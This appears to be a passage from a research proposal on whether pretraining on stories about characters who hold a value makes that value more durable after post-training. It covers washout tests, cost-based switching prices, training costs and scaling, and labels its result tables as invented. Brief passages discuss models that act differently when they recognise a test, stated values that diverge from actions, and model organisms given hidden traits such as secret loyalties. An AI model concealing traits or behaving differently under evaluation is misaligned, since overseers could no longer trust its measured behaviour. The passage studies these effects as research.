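Experimenters would also need to run the comparison in two ways. The first gives every model an equal training dose, meaning the same number of demonstrations. Matched models might then start the washout at 90 per cent and mismatched ones at 65, and a gap afterwards could simply reflect that head start. The second trains every model to equal initial strength, meaning that each assigns the same probability to acting on its value. The mismatched models will probably need more examples to get there, so neither comparison is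 entirely fair, but they test different things. An effect of 32 points with equal doses and 2 points with equal strength would show that pretraining makes a value easier to learn without making it last longer.

A large crossed effect in both comparisons, say above 25 points, would be strong evidence against pure construction. The description-only text would then help distinguish selection from recombination. The next table gives three more invented sets of results for adherence after washout, averaged over A and B.

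| Characters hold the taught value | Text only describes it | Neither | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 58% | 56% | Selection |
| 71% | 69% | 56% | Recombination |
| 58% | 57% | 56% | Construction |

If only the stories with characters help, post-training seems to use a character who already holds the value. If a description of the value helps nearly as much, the model needed the concept and could build the motive from it. If neither makes much difference, post-training can apparently build the motive without either.

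A small effect would be weak evidence unless its margin of error were narrow. Eight runs give a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an observed effect of zero would still be compatible with a true effect of around 7. A small effect also couldn't rule out recombination, since every model would have learned from ordinary text what it means to send something somewhere. Researchers could test for recombination by making the values depend on an invented fact, such as which maker's mark belongs to which town, and leaving the explanation out of some models' pretraining. If recombination occurs, those models should need more demonstrations.

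An intermediate effect of about 15 points would be the hardest to interpret. It could mean recombination, or selection with characters that appeared too rarely for the model to learn them well. Doubling the number of stories would help distinguish the two. If the effect then rose towards 30 points, the characters had probably appeared too rarely in the first run. If it stayed at 15, the comparison with descriptions would become more important.

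The three destinations also make relapse informative. Suppose a model read about people with value B, learned A in post-training, and then lost A. It might start sending atlases to branches that had never had them, or it might choose the nearest branch. If it chose branches that had never had atlases as often as the control copy that never learned A did, a character from pretraining would seem to have returned. Choosing the nearest branch would better fit the weakening of a motive that post-training had built.

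### Measuring the motive by what it costs

A model that acts on A whenever doing so is free may hardly care about it. The tests should therefore raise the cost step by step, as Baines and colleagues did with the price of a crew. A simple curve for the results is

*P*(acts on the value) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *bc*)))

where *c* is the extra cost in per cent, *a* measures how strongly the model favours the value when it costs nothing extra, and *b* measures how quickly that preference gives way. The model chooses the value half the time when *c* = *a*/*b*, which can serve as its switching price.

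Suppose *a* is 2 for two models, so both act on the value 88 per cent of the time when there is no extra cost. If *b* is 0.10 for the first and 0.04 for the second, their switching prices are 20 and 50 per cent. A test without costs would miss this difference.

The researchers could measure the point at which each model switches for several kinds of drawback, including spending money, taking up a user's time and having to tell a small lie. Together, these switching points would give each model a motivation profile. Since only differences between models matter, the researchers wouldn't have to decide how many minutes of waiting equal one lie.

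Comparing profiles would also show whether a model had acquired more of the character than post-training taught. In half of the pretraining runs, the characters who hold A or B could spend money freely but refuse to keep anyone waiting. In the other half, they could be stingy but patient. The demonstrations would show none of these habits. If the matched models reproduced the habits of the characters they had read about, a rule built from the demonstrations alone couldn't explain the result.

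A profile means little if the choices behind it are erratic. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred models' degrees of belief from their answers and tested whether these predicted the models' answers to new prompts. The predictions worked well for highly capable models, and predictability generally increased with capability. Researchers could check a profile the same way, by estimating a model's switching price from its choices about libraries and testing whether it predicts the model's choices about ovens. If the prediction failed, the model would have learned a collection of local habits instead of a value.

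Asking the model about its values would be a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* and the dispatch experiment show how far a model's stated preferences can differ from those it acts on. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) has models predict what they would do on a particular test item, and concludes that their self-descriptions are generic. Self-predictions are still worth recording, because a gap between prediction and behaviour that appeared only in mismatched models would be interesting, but they shouldn't count towards adherence.

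A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by changing what the explanation refers to and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The researchers could similarly put the same choice in an obvious quiz and in the middle of a long administrative task. If the model sent the atlas north in the quiz but to the harbour in the task, its quiz score would be a poor measure of its motive. Recognising tests would distort the crossed effect only if it happened more in some cells than in others, so the researchers should compare the difference between quiz and task choices across cells.

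### Models that the training has damaged

Training a model to have an unusual motive can also harm it in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examines model organisms, which are models deliberately given a trait so that researchers can study it. They included models trained to play characters, models with hidden traits such as secret loyalties, and models with emergent misalignment. Almost all had much less coherent preferences than the models they were trained from, and many followed instructions less well, even when their scores on a standard knowledge test had barely changed.

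Some models also brought up their training documents when the prompt didn't call for it. One group had trained on documents about an invented AI system called PRISM-4, and 15.2 per cent of the group's 18,584 answers mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional makers. In a sample of 300 of these answers, 41 per cent of the mentions had no connection with the prompt. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model answered PRISM-4.

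Commenters disputed part of this evidence. A developer of some of the models said the team had trained them without reasoning, which probably broke their reasoning. Another commenter said he would expect a model trained to flatter or joke to follow precise instructions less well, and that only the loss of coherent preferences might point to a real effect.

Such damage could easily be mistaken for selection in the crossed experiment. If mismatched models needed three times as many demonstrations to reach the same strength, the extra training might make them generally erratic. Their adherence would then fall faster during the washout, even if familiarity had no effect on durability. The researchers should compare all the cells on instruction following, preferences unrelated to A or B, and unprompted mentions of the planted characters. If the mismatched models scored worse, the researchers could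 repeat the training with more replay data or smaller steps until the difference disappeared.

### What it would cost

Pretraining a small model now takes modest compute. Minder and colleagues report using 790 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for their larger models.

| Size of model | 24 pretraining runs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
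| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 18,960 GPU-hours | about $38,000 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 151,200 GPU-hours | about $302,000 |

Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 an hour for an H100 GPU when they estimate that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost $2.75 million, and the table uses the same price. Adding description-only text for both values, with eight runs each, would raise the figures in the table by two-thirds. At the rate Slocum and colleagues paid for their synthetic documents, a billion tokens of stories would cost about $4,000 for each version.

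Much of the rest is freely available. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, took them through every later training stage, and released the models, data and code. Ettinger and colleagues released a 150-billion-token sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text for people with less computing power. The 24 runs are still necessary because no released model was trained on stories about characters who hold A or B, but researchers could use a tested training recipe and change only the stories.

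They could save more compute by introducing the characters in midtraining. Starting from one finished base model, they would train copies on the three kinds of stories mixed with replay data, then continue as before. They would need to tune the amount of replay data. When Qi and colleagues gave a model 50 billion tokens of further training on mathematics, it did best with 8 billion tokens of general text in the mixture, and worse with 1.6 or 16 billion.

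The cheaper version, which adds the stories in midtraining, would be a weaker test of what pretraining contributes. Tice and colleagues found that documents added near the end worked nearly as well as documents spread throughout, but Minder and colleagues found that late comments had no effect on their models' choices in the dilemmas. The model must also be large enough to learn from the documents. Baines and colleagues midtrained a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on 1, 5 and 50 million tokens, and none of these amounts changed its behaviour. A large effect would therefore be informative, but the absence of one might only mean that the stories came too late or the model was too small.

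### Whether small models can predict large ones

Biologists face a similar difficulty when they study one species to learn about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes a philosophical debate over how such organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing them. There is already evidence that a language model's size matters. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, the benefit of early comments in the moral dilemmas was about 2 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 18 points for those with 3 billion. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would probably have concluded that pretraining hardly mattered.

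The larger models had also been trained on five times as much text, so parameter count may not be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues found that parameter count and the amount of training text interact. After pretraining on 80 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters was no better at mathematics than one with 1 billion. After pretraining on 160 billion tokens and supervised finetuning, the larger model solved 26.4 per cent of problems by majority vote, compared with 14.2 per cent for the smaller one.

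A single small experiment is therefore a poor guide, but a trend across several model sizes could be a better one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They could predict a model's performance after reinforcement learning from how well it had learned to predict the pretraining games. They found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. These results are only mildly encouraging for experiments on values, because values don't have right answers as chess moves do.

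The midtraining version would be the practical way to test larger models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Olmo models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that are available as base models and at each stage of post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds an open model with 16 billion parameters that uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. If the crossed effect grew steadily with model size, we could reasonably expect a substantial effect in somewhat larger models too.

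The largest models also differ in how much post-training they receive. Minder and colleagues point out that some developers already spend about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a far larger share than a 1.7-billion-parameter model receives from a few thousand demonstrations. Researchers could vary this share without building a larger model by repeating the experiment with post-training at 1, 10 and 50 per cent of total computation, including versions that use reinforcement learning. If the crossed effect fell from 32 points to 5 as the share rose, the selection view would describe lightly post-trained models much better than the ones developers are now building.
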